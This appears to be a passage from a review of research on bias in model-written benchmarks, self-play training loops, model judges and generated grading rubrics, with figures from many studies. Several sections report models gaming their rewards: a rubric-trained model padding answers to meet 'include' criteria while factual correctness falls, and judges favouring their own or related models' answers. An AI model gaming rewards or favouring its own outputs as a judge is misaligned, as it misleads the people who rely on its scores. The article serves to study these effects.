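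There is good evidence for two of the three models that writing alone creates a bias. Xu and colleagues tested whether the bias differed between conditions, not whether each average differed from zero. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, the writing-only bias was significantly stronger for translation into English than out of it. For Claude, it was −0.09 into English and −0.08 out of English, and the difference was not significant. When the models both wrote and judged, the same comparison was significant for all three in both languages tested, Bemba and Aymara.

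### Why a model's own texts suit it

In the standard procedure, the model wrote a source text and a reference translation together. This could lead to *translatability bias*, in which a model writes only sentences it can already translate. Xu and colleagues tested this by also asking for source texts alone. For Gemini's Bemba texts, the MetricX error score was 8.49 when the model wrote only the source and 2.73 when it wrote both. The drop was much smaller for GPT-4.1 (5.33 to 4.76) and Claude (4.07 to 3.89).

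Translatability bias can make a benchmark too easy, but it doesn't explain why the model that wrote the texts comes first, since texts that are easier to translate may be easier for every model. The self-bias also remained without the reference translations. Averaged over the three models and two languages in this comparison (Bemba and Aymara), it was −0.44 with source texts alone and −0.42 with source texts and reference translations.

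Xu and colleagues put more weight on what could be called *generation bias*, in which a model that writes a language poorly produces texts in its own narrow, repetitive style and handles that style better than its rivals do. They measured similarity by counting shared sequences of characters, with 100 meaning identical. GPT-4.1's Aymara texts scored 40.8 against one another, despite covering different topics, and about 33 against the other models' texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts broke down into repeating a word or phrase over and over, while none of Claude's did.

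Gemini removed the repetition from its own broken texts slightly more often than GPT-4.1 and Claude did. The repetition remained in 90% of Gemini's translations of the Aymara texts, compared with 94% for both GPT-4.1 and Claude. For the Bemba texts, the figures were 81% for Gemini, 87% for GPT-4.1 and 95% for Claude. These gaps amount to only a few translations, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't explain much of the bias.

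Translation out of English is a better test of the explanation because all three models write varied English. Vocabulary variety in their English texts differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations between any two models, compared with 0.66 to 1.49 in the low-resource languages. As the explanation predicts, the self-bias for translation from English into Bemba and Aymara was small and had no consistent direction, ranging from −0.15 to 0.14. Selecting the most varied source texts also reduced the writing-only bias. These findings fit the small role of style in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where the models worked in a language they write well.

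### Where the bias is small and the rankings hold

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-ended chatbot questions instead of translation. The self-bias of Gemini and Claude was close to zero in English (−0.018 and 0.005) and small in Korean (0.068 and −0.038), while GPT-4.1's was about −0.21 in both languages. In Bemba, Gemini's bias grew to −0.39 and Claude's to −0.18, but GPT-4.1's barely changed, at −0.22. Poor command of a language therefore seems to explain much of the bias for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT-4.1.

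A low figure may also mean that a test's scores are too close to the maximum to differ much. For Chinese-to-English translation, average scores were between 5.5 and 6 out of 6. Each model still scored its own translations highest, but by at most 0.09 points.

The benchmarks were more reliable for models that had not written them. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each wrote a benchmark for Bemba, and all three benchmarks ranked three weaker open models in the same order: Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large, Qwen3-32B. The largest disagreement was over Qwen, which GPT-4.1's benchmark placed about a quarter of a rank lower than the others did. A developer could reasonably use such a test to rank other models that differ clearly in quality. Using it to choose between versions of the model that wrote it is much riskier, because those versions are likely to be close in quality and to share that model's habits.

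These estimates come from only three models, and they use the other two models' benchmarks in place of the truth because no people ranked the translations. Those benchmarks have biases of their own, which makes the estimates too large. Suppose three translators are equally good, so that each deserves an average rank of 2, and there are no ties. If every benchmark moves its author up to 1.8, the other two translators fall to 2.1. The formula then gives 1.8 − 2.1 = −0.3, although the benchmark moved its author by only 0.2. An error that all three benchmarks share would make the estimates too small. If they all overrated Gemini by the same amount, the formula would not detect it.

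Using MetricX removes the models' bias as judges, but the writing-only figures still compare a model's rank on its own texts with its rank on texts by the other two models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human rankings would be needed to separate favouritism from real differences in quality.

### Later results from other tasks

Three 2026 studies looked for a similar advantage in other tasks and found little or none. Two of them had safeguards that would remove some of the causes Yuan and colleagues identified.

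*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 1,800 code-completion tasks written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. After adjusting for differences in the models, programming languages, task types and lengths, the effect of being made by the same company as the generator on a model's chance of passing a task was small and not statistically significant. The models' rankings were also similar across the three generators' tasks, with correlations of at least 0.91.

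In this test, a hidden program checks whether the completed code works, so a model gains nothing by matching its relative's wrong answer unless the program contains the same mistake. Two reviewers also examined each task. The task types came from an analysis of more than a billion interactions with real programmers, which limited the generators' choice of topics. This makes the result compatible with Yuan and colleagues' finding that wrong answer keys cause most of the self-bias. The result also concerns newer relatives of the generators, whose advantage could be weaker than the generators' own.

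The way a test selects its questions can even put the model that wrote them at a disadvantage. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had a model write passages containing a flaw, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest, and then try to find the flaw. If it succeeded, it had to write a harder version, and the question entered the test once the model failed. Selecting questions that the model failed lowers its score, which could hide an advantage from familiar style or topics. A model can also fail its own questions without such a procedure. *AutoCode*, a 2025 study of programming contests, found that language models can write sound problems they cannot solve.

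A simple comparison of scores can exaggerate self-bias, because developers often choose strong models as generators. In *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's motives, models from the generators' families scored 5.88 percentage points higher than the rest. The lead was no larger on the tasks that a model had written, so these models probably scored higher because they were better.

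A generated test can give misleading scores and still rank systems usefully. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) examined tests of search engines in which a language model writes the queries. According to the summary in *STCALIR* (2026), the generated queries made systems look better than they were, but the rankings had a Kendall's τ correlation of 0.72 to 0.91 with those from human queries. Kendall's τ compares the order of every pair of systems. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.72 means that 14% of pairs are in opposite order in the two rankings. That might be acceptable for separating good systems from bad ones, but less so for choosing between two close competitors.

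*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest experiment on open-ended questions. Twelve models wrote 35 questions each, answered all 420 and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. With self-scores excluded, models scored on average only 0.039 points higher on their own questions than on other models' questions. Individual results ranged from 0.41 points higher for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.47 points lower for Grok 4.1 Fast. Margalit and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive and report no significance tests for them, because the scores for each question are not independent.

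Without answer keys or self-scoring, a model could gain an advantage only through its choice and wording of questions. However, the generators often wrote the same questions. Eleven questions appeared word for word in the sets of two to six models, and another 36 groups of questions were paraphrases of one another. One of the researchers counted 346 distinct tasks among the 420. Repetition was highest in reasoning and logic, at 38%. If several models write the same question, none gains a special advantage from it, but the test gives that question too much weight. A self-bias near zero is therefore not evidence that a test covers its field well, because comparing generators cannot detect a skew they all share.

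## Experiments on what models choose to ask when writing training questions

Developers can teach a model the contents of a document by training it on questions about the document. A generator reads a passage and writes a question, a model answers it from the same passage, and developers train the target model on the resulting pairs. This helps because a model trained only on the raw text can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. But the generator chooses what to ask about, and if it writes no questions about a passage, the target model may never learn what the passage contains, even if every question and answer is correct.

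### Coverage within a document

*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin et al., 2026) measured which parts of a document model-written training questions draw on. The team used three collections: the source file of one machine-learning paper, the records of ten patients, and 16 research papers. Two sizes of the same open model, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, generated the questions. For each question, the model received a random window of text and one of five types of prompt, which asked for a factual question, a request for a summary, a request to put information into a set format, a practical use of the material, or a creative discussion. This produced about 4,000 questions for the single paper and 65,000 for each of the larger collections.

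Qwen3-32B then picked out up to three quotations that each question relied on. Coverage, the share of the text inside at least one quotation, reached 93.0–94.2% for the single paper, 75.5–86.4% for the patient records and 78.4–81.6% for the research papers. Most of that coverage came from early questions, and later ones mainly returned to text already used. Even within one prompt type, much of the text was either untouched or used five or more times. The coverage figures may be too high, because a request to summarise a section can count towards coverage even if the answer leaves out most of the details.

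Different prompt types often led models to the same parts of the text. Alimaskina and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard overlap, the amount of text both prompt types used divided by the amount at least one used. If one type draws on sentences 1 to 6 and another on sentences 4 to 9, they share three of nine sentences, an overlap of 0.33. The average overlap was 0.55–0.68 for the single paper and 0.39–0.46 for the larger collections.

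Some overlap would occur by chance. If five prompt types each covered the same amount of text independently and together covered 94%, each would cover about 43% and any two would overlap by about 0.28. The same calculation gives 0.14–0.20 for the larger collections. The measured overlaps are roughly two to three times these values, so the prompt types seem to concentrate on the same passages.

### Why more questions or prompts may not help

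Generating more questions does not change what the generator tends to ask about. Suppose each new question has a 1% chance of being about a prominent paragraph and a 0.005% chance of being about an obscure one. After 4,000 questions, the prominent paragraph has about 40, and there is an 82% chance that the obscure one has none. After 8,000, the prominent paragraph has about 80, and there is still a 67% chance that the obscure one has none.

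More varied prompts help only if they lead to different passages and suit the material. Alimaskina and colleagues tested this on a table with 600 cells, using Qwen3-32B to write 5,000 questions with each prompt type. The factual prompt covered 504 cells, and 99.5% of its questions had support in the table. The summary prompt covered 385 cells, the formatting prompt 187, the practical prompt 19 and the creative prompt none. For each of these four prompts, between 48% and 90% of the questions had no support in the table. Even the factual prompt covered the table unevenly. It missed 96 cells, whereas 5,000 questions about randomly chosen cells would miss fewer than one on average.

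### Banners, leftover markup and fixed sentences

How a passage is presented also affects whether the generator asks about it. In each window of the machine-learning paper, the team chose a short, inconspicuous paragraph and, without changing its text, put a banner above it labeling it the most important passage in the excerpt. The share of questions that drew on the paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. The test can't separate the effect of the banner's wording from the effect of its layout.

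Leftover web markup had a stronger effect on what the models asked. The team scattered copies of an HTML-like fragment containing invented identifiers, figures and names through the documents. Because the windows overlap, a few copies can appear in many of them. With 30 copies in a document, between 54% and 67% of windows contained at least half a copy. Six generators from three model families asked about the fragment at high rates, and larger models were not reliably better at ignoring it. On the machine-learning paper, 92% of Qwen3-32B's questions drew on the fragment, compared with 83% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. This was a stress test with heavy contamination, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary documents.

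Alimaskina and colleagues then tried two changes to the procedure. In one, they requested four questions at once, each about a different aspect of the window. In the other, they assigned each question a fixed sentence and supplied the preceding text only as background. The table gives the average percentage of questions that drew on the fragment.

| Procedure | Machine-learning paper | Patient records | Research papers |
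|---|---|---|---|
| Generator chooses freely | 85.3 | 52.6 | 61.8 |
| Four different questions at once | 75.4 | 32.1 | 42.8 |
| One fixed sentence per question | 52.9 | 17.4 | 17.5 |

Fixed sentences work better because they leave the generator little choice about what to ask, but questions tied to one sentence can miss connections between distant parts of a document. The team measured only how strongly the fragment attracted questions, so the results don't show how evenly either procedure covers the rest of the text.

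The study shows a selection bias in the training questions, but it did not measure how much that bias changes a model trained on them, or test whether the bias would grow if that model wrote the next set.

### Models that set their own practice problems

Other researchers have run training loops in which a model learns from problems that it, or a copy of it, has written. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model and no outside problems. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the Solver, answers each one ten times. Training treats the Solver's most common answer to each problem as correct.

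If p is the share of the Solver's answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − 1/2| − repetition penalty,

with a minimum of zero. Before the penalty, a problem earns the full reward when half the answers agree and only 0.2 when nine out of ten agree. The penalty is larger when many problems in the same batch have similar wording. The updated Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and the Solver trains on those for which three to seven of its ten answers agreed. The next round starts with both updated models.

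Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which one model played both roles. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, with Google's Gemini checking the labels. The scores are averages over seven human-made mathematics tests.

| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels | Score, one model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
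| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

The exact label accuracy is uncertain because a separate check with GPT-4o gave different figures (79%, 69% and 63% for the first three rounds), but both checks showed a clear decline. The decline is partly due to harder problems. The Solver from round 1 answered 59% of that round's problems correctly but only 47% of round 3's. Majority voting also can't correct a mistake that the Solver makes consistently. As with the self-written answer keys in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the mistake is recorded as the correct answer, and here the model also trains on it.

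Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the falling scores. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after round 1, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until its label accuracy was 48.8%. They suggest model collapse as another cause. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because wrong labels may harm a small model more than a large one.

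Performance declined in longer runs. *R-Diverse* (Li, He, et al., 2026) found that R-Zero's score fell from 49.1 in round 3 to 42.9 in round 5. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang, et al., 2026) continued for ten rounds and measured a final score of 34.6, below the untrained model's 46.2 in the same evaluation.

### Faulty problems and disguised repetition

Many of the problems had no proper answer because they lacked a condition or contradicted themselves. Li, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 problems per round and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge them. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in round 1 to 39.5% in round 5.

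R-Zero's filter made this worse. Only 27.6% of the problems that passed it in round 5 were valid, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to improve quality because very low agreement often indicates a badly posed problem. A likely reason is that faulty and difficult problems can both produce divided answers, which the filter selects for. The filter still had some value, since removing it lowered the three-round mathematics score from 49.1 to 47.4.

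To test whether the faulty problems do harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 problems. Both contained the same 766 valid problems. The other 507 were faulty in one set and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The model scored 46.5 after training on the faulty set and 49.9 after the repaired one. This is good evidence that faulty problems contribute to the decline, although a stronger model's repairs may also have improved the problems in other ways.

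The problems also became more alike. Li, Huang and colleagues grouped them by mathematical task and found that the five most common types rose from 17% of the training problems in round 1 to 69% in round 5. R-Zero's repetition penalty didn't detect much of this similarity because it compares wording. It split the most common type in round 5 into 22 separate groups, so each variant received only a small penalty.

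The penalty also doesn't account for earlier rounds. Li, He and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new problems with the most similar ones from previous rounds, and the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%. The growing stock of old problems can't fully explain this rise, although it does make matches more likely. Their own method stores past problems and compares the steps needed to solve them, and its share of repeats fell from 59% to 53% while the stock grew in the same way. The method's score was still rising in round 5, when it reached 52.6.

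Measures of varied wording can be misleading when the length of the text changes. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tracked the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's problems. It fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered just as the problems became sharply longer. Longer texts contain more different word pairs.

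*Questioning the Questions* also tests a remedy, R-Quest, which uses a validity check and a novelty check. The validity check trains the Solver to reject faulty problems. The novelty check compares each new problem with K = 8 others from the same batch and gives the Challenger no reward if any of them is of the same type. A problem whose type makes up a share p of the batch passes the novelty check with a probability of about (1 − p)^8, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. R-Quest scored 51.9 after ten rounds. The score eventually collapsed without the validity check, but it declined more mildly without the novelty check and stayed above the untrained model's score, so valid problems seem to matter more than varied ones for keeping the gains. Doubling K to 16 made the problems more varied but lowered the scores, perhaps because it also rejected harder versions of familiar problems.

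R-Zero clearly shows a loop's output narrowing from round to round, but it is weaker evidence that a skewed resource passes its skew on to the next generator. The Challenger does not train on the Solver's data, and the Solver's answers influence it only through the reward, so the narrowing may come mainly from the Challenger learning which problems earn rewards.

### Program checks, documents and human examples

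Some systems replace the majority vote with a check from outside the model. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes and solves coding tasks, and running the code supplies the correct answers. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the model's output still became less varied during this kind of training, though more slowly when the researchers stopped updating the model in its question-writing role. Despite its code checks, Absolute Zero scored lower in mathematics than R-Zero (46.4 against 49.9) in Huang and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, although Absolute Zero practises on code and R-Zero on mathematics.

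A separate check on which tasks enter training also matters. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) examines a loop with two safeguards: a program that computes the true answers and a gate that admits or rejects tasks. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), it found that collapse is the normal result when either fails. Many subjects have no equivalent of running code to check an answer. The survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that in such subjects the model writing the questions will favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones such as subtle metaphors.

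Documents can supply both topics and answers. In *SPICE* (2025), the Challenger writes questions and answers from a document that the Solver can't see. The average score for Qwen3-4B-Base was 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. But the Challenger chooses what to ask about within each document, so the selection problem that Alimaskina and colleagues measured can still occur.

*CasePlay* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that the choice of what to ask affects the trained model. Its developers used 4,281 medical case reports and found that SPICE's questions soon stopped reaching new material, and coverage levelled off at 33%. In CasePlay, the model first lists up to four clinical points in each report, such as a diagnostic clue or the course of a symptom, and then writes questions about each point. Coverage rose to 42%. When the developers removed the list but kept the rest of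 the method, 64.5% of the questions were about diagnosis, and the average score on seven tests fell from 66.2 to 64.9.

The 1.3-point difference is modest, and an average over seven tests doesn't show whether the model got worse at the topics that the diagnosis-heavy questions neglected. Listing eight points per report raised coverage slightly, to 43%, but accuracy fell, possibly because the points became too narrow or too similar. The model also writes the list of points itself, so the questions can still miss anything it leaves out.

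A small number of human-written examples can also help stabilize the loop. Yu and colleagues gave the Challenger up to five human examples at a time and mixed human problems into the Solver's training. They drew both from a 1% or 5% sample of a collection of 232,000 problems (about 2,300 or 11,600 problems). The variety and length of the generated problems stayed stable. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score over nine tests was 53.7 for R-Zero, 55.1 with the 1% sample and 56.7 with the 5% sample. Some of the gain may come from training the Solver directly on human problems rather than from better Challenger questions. When Yu and colleagues used human problems from a single subject, the model generally improved most in that subject.

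## Experiments on related generators, judges and grading guidance

Besides questions, a test or training set needs a way to decide which answers are good, and developers often use a model for this. A judge may favour its own answers or those of a model that learned from it, and a model that writes the grading criteria may leave out something important. Researchers have measured these effects separately, mostly in a single round.

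### Judges that favour their own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above others of equal quality. The best-known early study is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person. It picked the better summary and, in a separate task, identified its own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. It also favoured its own summaries by a much larger margin than people did, who preferred them to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%.

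The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were right over 90% of the time, and their self-preference had risen along with their accuracy. This suggests that the models favoured their own text because they recognised it, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it. The models were also inconsistent judges: when the two summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%.

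A judge model may prefer its own answer because that answer is correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers, and examined pairs in which only one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own mathematics answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one in the pair.

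Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured the difference:

excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

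On a test of factual knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65%, compared with 42% for other models' wrong answers. Only the difference of 23 percentage points counts as self-preference.

The team repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the new baseline, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The self-preference that remained was clearest in larger models. The excess was negative in the news-summary experiment, where GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose an inferior summary of its own than an inferior one by another model. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so its errors affect that result. The matching is also imperfect, because two answers can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. Still, the study is a strong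 reason to distrust older estimates that lack such a control.

Style may explain part of it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that giving different models' answers a uniform style reduced self-preference.

### Preference leakage

Style can pass from one model to another through training data. *Preference leakage* is a judge's favour towards a model trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three ways in which the generator of the training data and the judge can be related:

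- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers built it by fine-tuning the other model or trained it on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers and called these copies students. The three large models then judged pairs of students on two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

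On AlpacaEval, two of the Mistral students had these win rates against each other:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 45.95% | 54.05% |

Each judge ranks its own student first. The *preference leakage score* is the average, across the two students, of the percentage by which a student's win rate exceeds its own average when its teacher is the judge. Both students gain 9.15 points, which is 19.9% of one student's average (45.95) and 16.9% of the other's (54.05), so the score is 18.4%.

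When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to d / (4m(1 − m)), where d is the gap between the win rates the two judges give a student and m is that student's average win rate. For evenly matched students, 4m(1 − m) is close to 1, so the score is almost equal to the gap (18.3 points here). The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which of them is biased, and it would be zero if both favoured the same student equally. To look for the source of the bias, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Relative to those people's verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least.

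The scores below are averages over the two benchmarks.

| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero could mean that neither GPT-4o nor Llama favours its student, or that the two have similar tastes.

Leakage was lower when the judge was less closely related to the generator. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when closely related models (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) judged, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The score was 5.2% when students were trained on pairs of answers that the generators had only ranked, not written. When the generator's data was mixed with other data, the score rose with the generator's share, and no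 threshold separated safe mixtures from unsafe ones.

The test of inheritance is the most relevant to feedback loops. The researchers used each trained Mistral student's answers to train a new Mistral student, and the original large models judged the result. The score was 19.3% with the same prompts and 22.3% with different ones, so the preference remained almost intact after a second step but did not grow. The researchers stopped after that step and did not train any judge on the students' answers.

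Li and colleagues consider leakage harder to detect than self-preference, because an evaluator can easily see whether the judge is also one of the models being evaluated, but developers seldom publish what their models trained on. Asking the judge doesn't help. The three judges picked out their own student's answer from a pair in only 30% to 52% of cases, when guessing would give 50%, so recognition seems an unlikely cause of leakage. Yet the answers do carry traces of their source, since a small classifier trained on them could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Removing distinctive style from the answers cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%.

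There is little evidence from real leaderboards. Three models from the GPT-trained Vicuna family ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which used a GPT-4 model as judge, than on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A judge usually works from guidance, which a model may also have written. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe how such guidance enters training:

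1. A strong model reads a prompt and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The target model writes 16 answers to the prompt.
3. A judge checks every answer against every criterion.
4. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria.
5. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

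The reward is Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j, where w_j is the weight of criterion j and c_j is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating.

A criterion missing from the rubric adds nothing to this sum. Suppose the prompt is about chest pain and the rubric asks for likely causes (weight 1.0), suitable tests (0.7) and clear headings (0.3), but not for advice to call an ambulance. Answer A meets all three criteria and never mentions an ambulance, so its reward is 1. Answer B gives the causes, the tests and the ambulance advice but has no headings, so its reward is 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. Training makes answers like A more likely. With the ambulance advice as a fourth criterion of weight 1.0, A would get 0.67 and B would get 0.90.

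The omission can thus leave a skill untrained and also reward the model for dropping it in favour of whatever the rubric lists. If the same generator writes the test rubrics and leaves out the same criterion, scores will rise even as the model stops giving the ambulance advice.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub, the model-written collection. Three leading models then judged the medical model's answers against the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they could not. On a seven-point scale, scores for completeness rose by 1.07, but those for factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness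 by 2.91.

The likely reason is what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation. They did not train a comparison model on rebalanced rubrics, and the judges without rubrics were also models.

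An outside test with a similar design may not reveal the problem. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, but 76.1% of the rubrics' weight also rewards answers for including something. The trained model's HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training, although judges without rubrics preferred the original model's answers on this test too.

A weak judge causes a separate problem by wrongly crediting criteria. When GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards for the medical model, the share of newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge can correct these mistakes but can't make up for missing criteria.

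### Model-written and expert-written rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how much generated rubrics leave out. It collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already marked the better one. Experts wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Seven models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had generated, and with the experts' rubric. The table gives the share of pairs on which each of three of these models agreed with people.

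| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across all seven models, the expert rubrics were 22 to 28 points better than the generated ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria. Of the criteria the methods produced, 54% to 76% matched none of the experts'.

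One prompt was a request for code that converts every possible SQL query into another format. The experts' rubric required an answer to admit that this is unrealistic. The generated rubric required particular programming libraries, and the judge using it rejected the answer that admitted this. Another prompt was a question about what savings of 120,000 would amount to after 30 years, with no interest rate given. The experts wanted the model to ask for the rate, but the generated rubric rewarded a calculation with an invented one.

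Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 48.0% of pairs with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two expert criteria per prompt. As with the training questions, repeated sampling seems to keep producing the same ideas.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues chose hard cases, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. But *GenRubric* (2026) also found weak agreement on 700 prompts, mostly from health, finance and law. It compared rankings of eight models' answers under expert rubrics and under rubrics written by Qwen3.5-397B. The rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

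The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that the GER-Eval study found generated rubrics to be consistent within one model but considerably different between models. A developer who uses one model's rubrics for everything therefore adopts that model's criteria for a good answer.

General principles written by models have had less direct testing. In a method called OpenRubrics, a model derives rules and principles from answers that people have ranked. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people on 58.1% of pairs with OpenRubrics criteria and on 85.3% with the experts' criteria.

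The wording of judging instructions also affects leakage scores. When Li and colleagues rewrote the instructions for their judges, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard but fell from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval.

### Where generated rubrics help

Despite these gaps, generated rubrics can work well as rewards. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

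| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The generated rubric did almost four points better with the reference answer, which gives the generator outside information about what a good answer contains. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model instead combined its own attempts into a reference answer and wrote a rubric from it. For two of three models, the results were similar to those with physicians' rubrics.

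These results are compatible with the low recovery rates because training only needs the rubric to put most answers in roughly the right order, and an average score can hide a decline on a few neglected criteria. In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-4o-mini gave both the rewards and the final scores, so some of the gains over the untrained model may reflect that judge's mistakes.

Five experts also gave high ratings to generated rubrics from *AdaRubric* (2026) for 60 tasks in which a model operates websites and other tools. The generated rubrics scored 4.1 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.5 for expert-designed ones. The main difference was in unusual situations, such as a website showing a CAPTCHA.

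Some missing criteria can be recovered. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that showing the generator rubrics for similar prompts made its rubrics more like those people write. Tkachenko and colleagues have a model write an answer that meets every criterion in the current rubric. A second model, which sees only the prompt and the answer, looks for anything missing, and its findings become new criteria. The finished rubrics agreed with expert rubrics 9% more closely than those from the best rival method, and training on them gave 4.5% better results on HealthBench.

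However, a later step in the procedure could introduce a bias. It removes any criterion that a weaker model's answers meet noticeably more often than a stronger model's, on the assumption that such a criterion rewards the wrong thing. If newer models have developed a fault, such as padding their answers, this step could remove a criterion that penalises that fault.

### Self-preference under a rubric

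Precise criteria do not stop a judge from favouring itself. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated

self-preference ratio = rate at which the judge wrongly passes its own answers / rate at which it wrongly passes unrelated models' answers.

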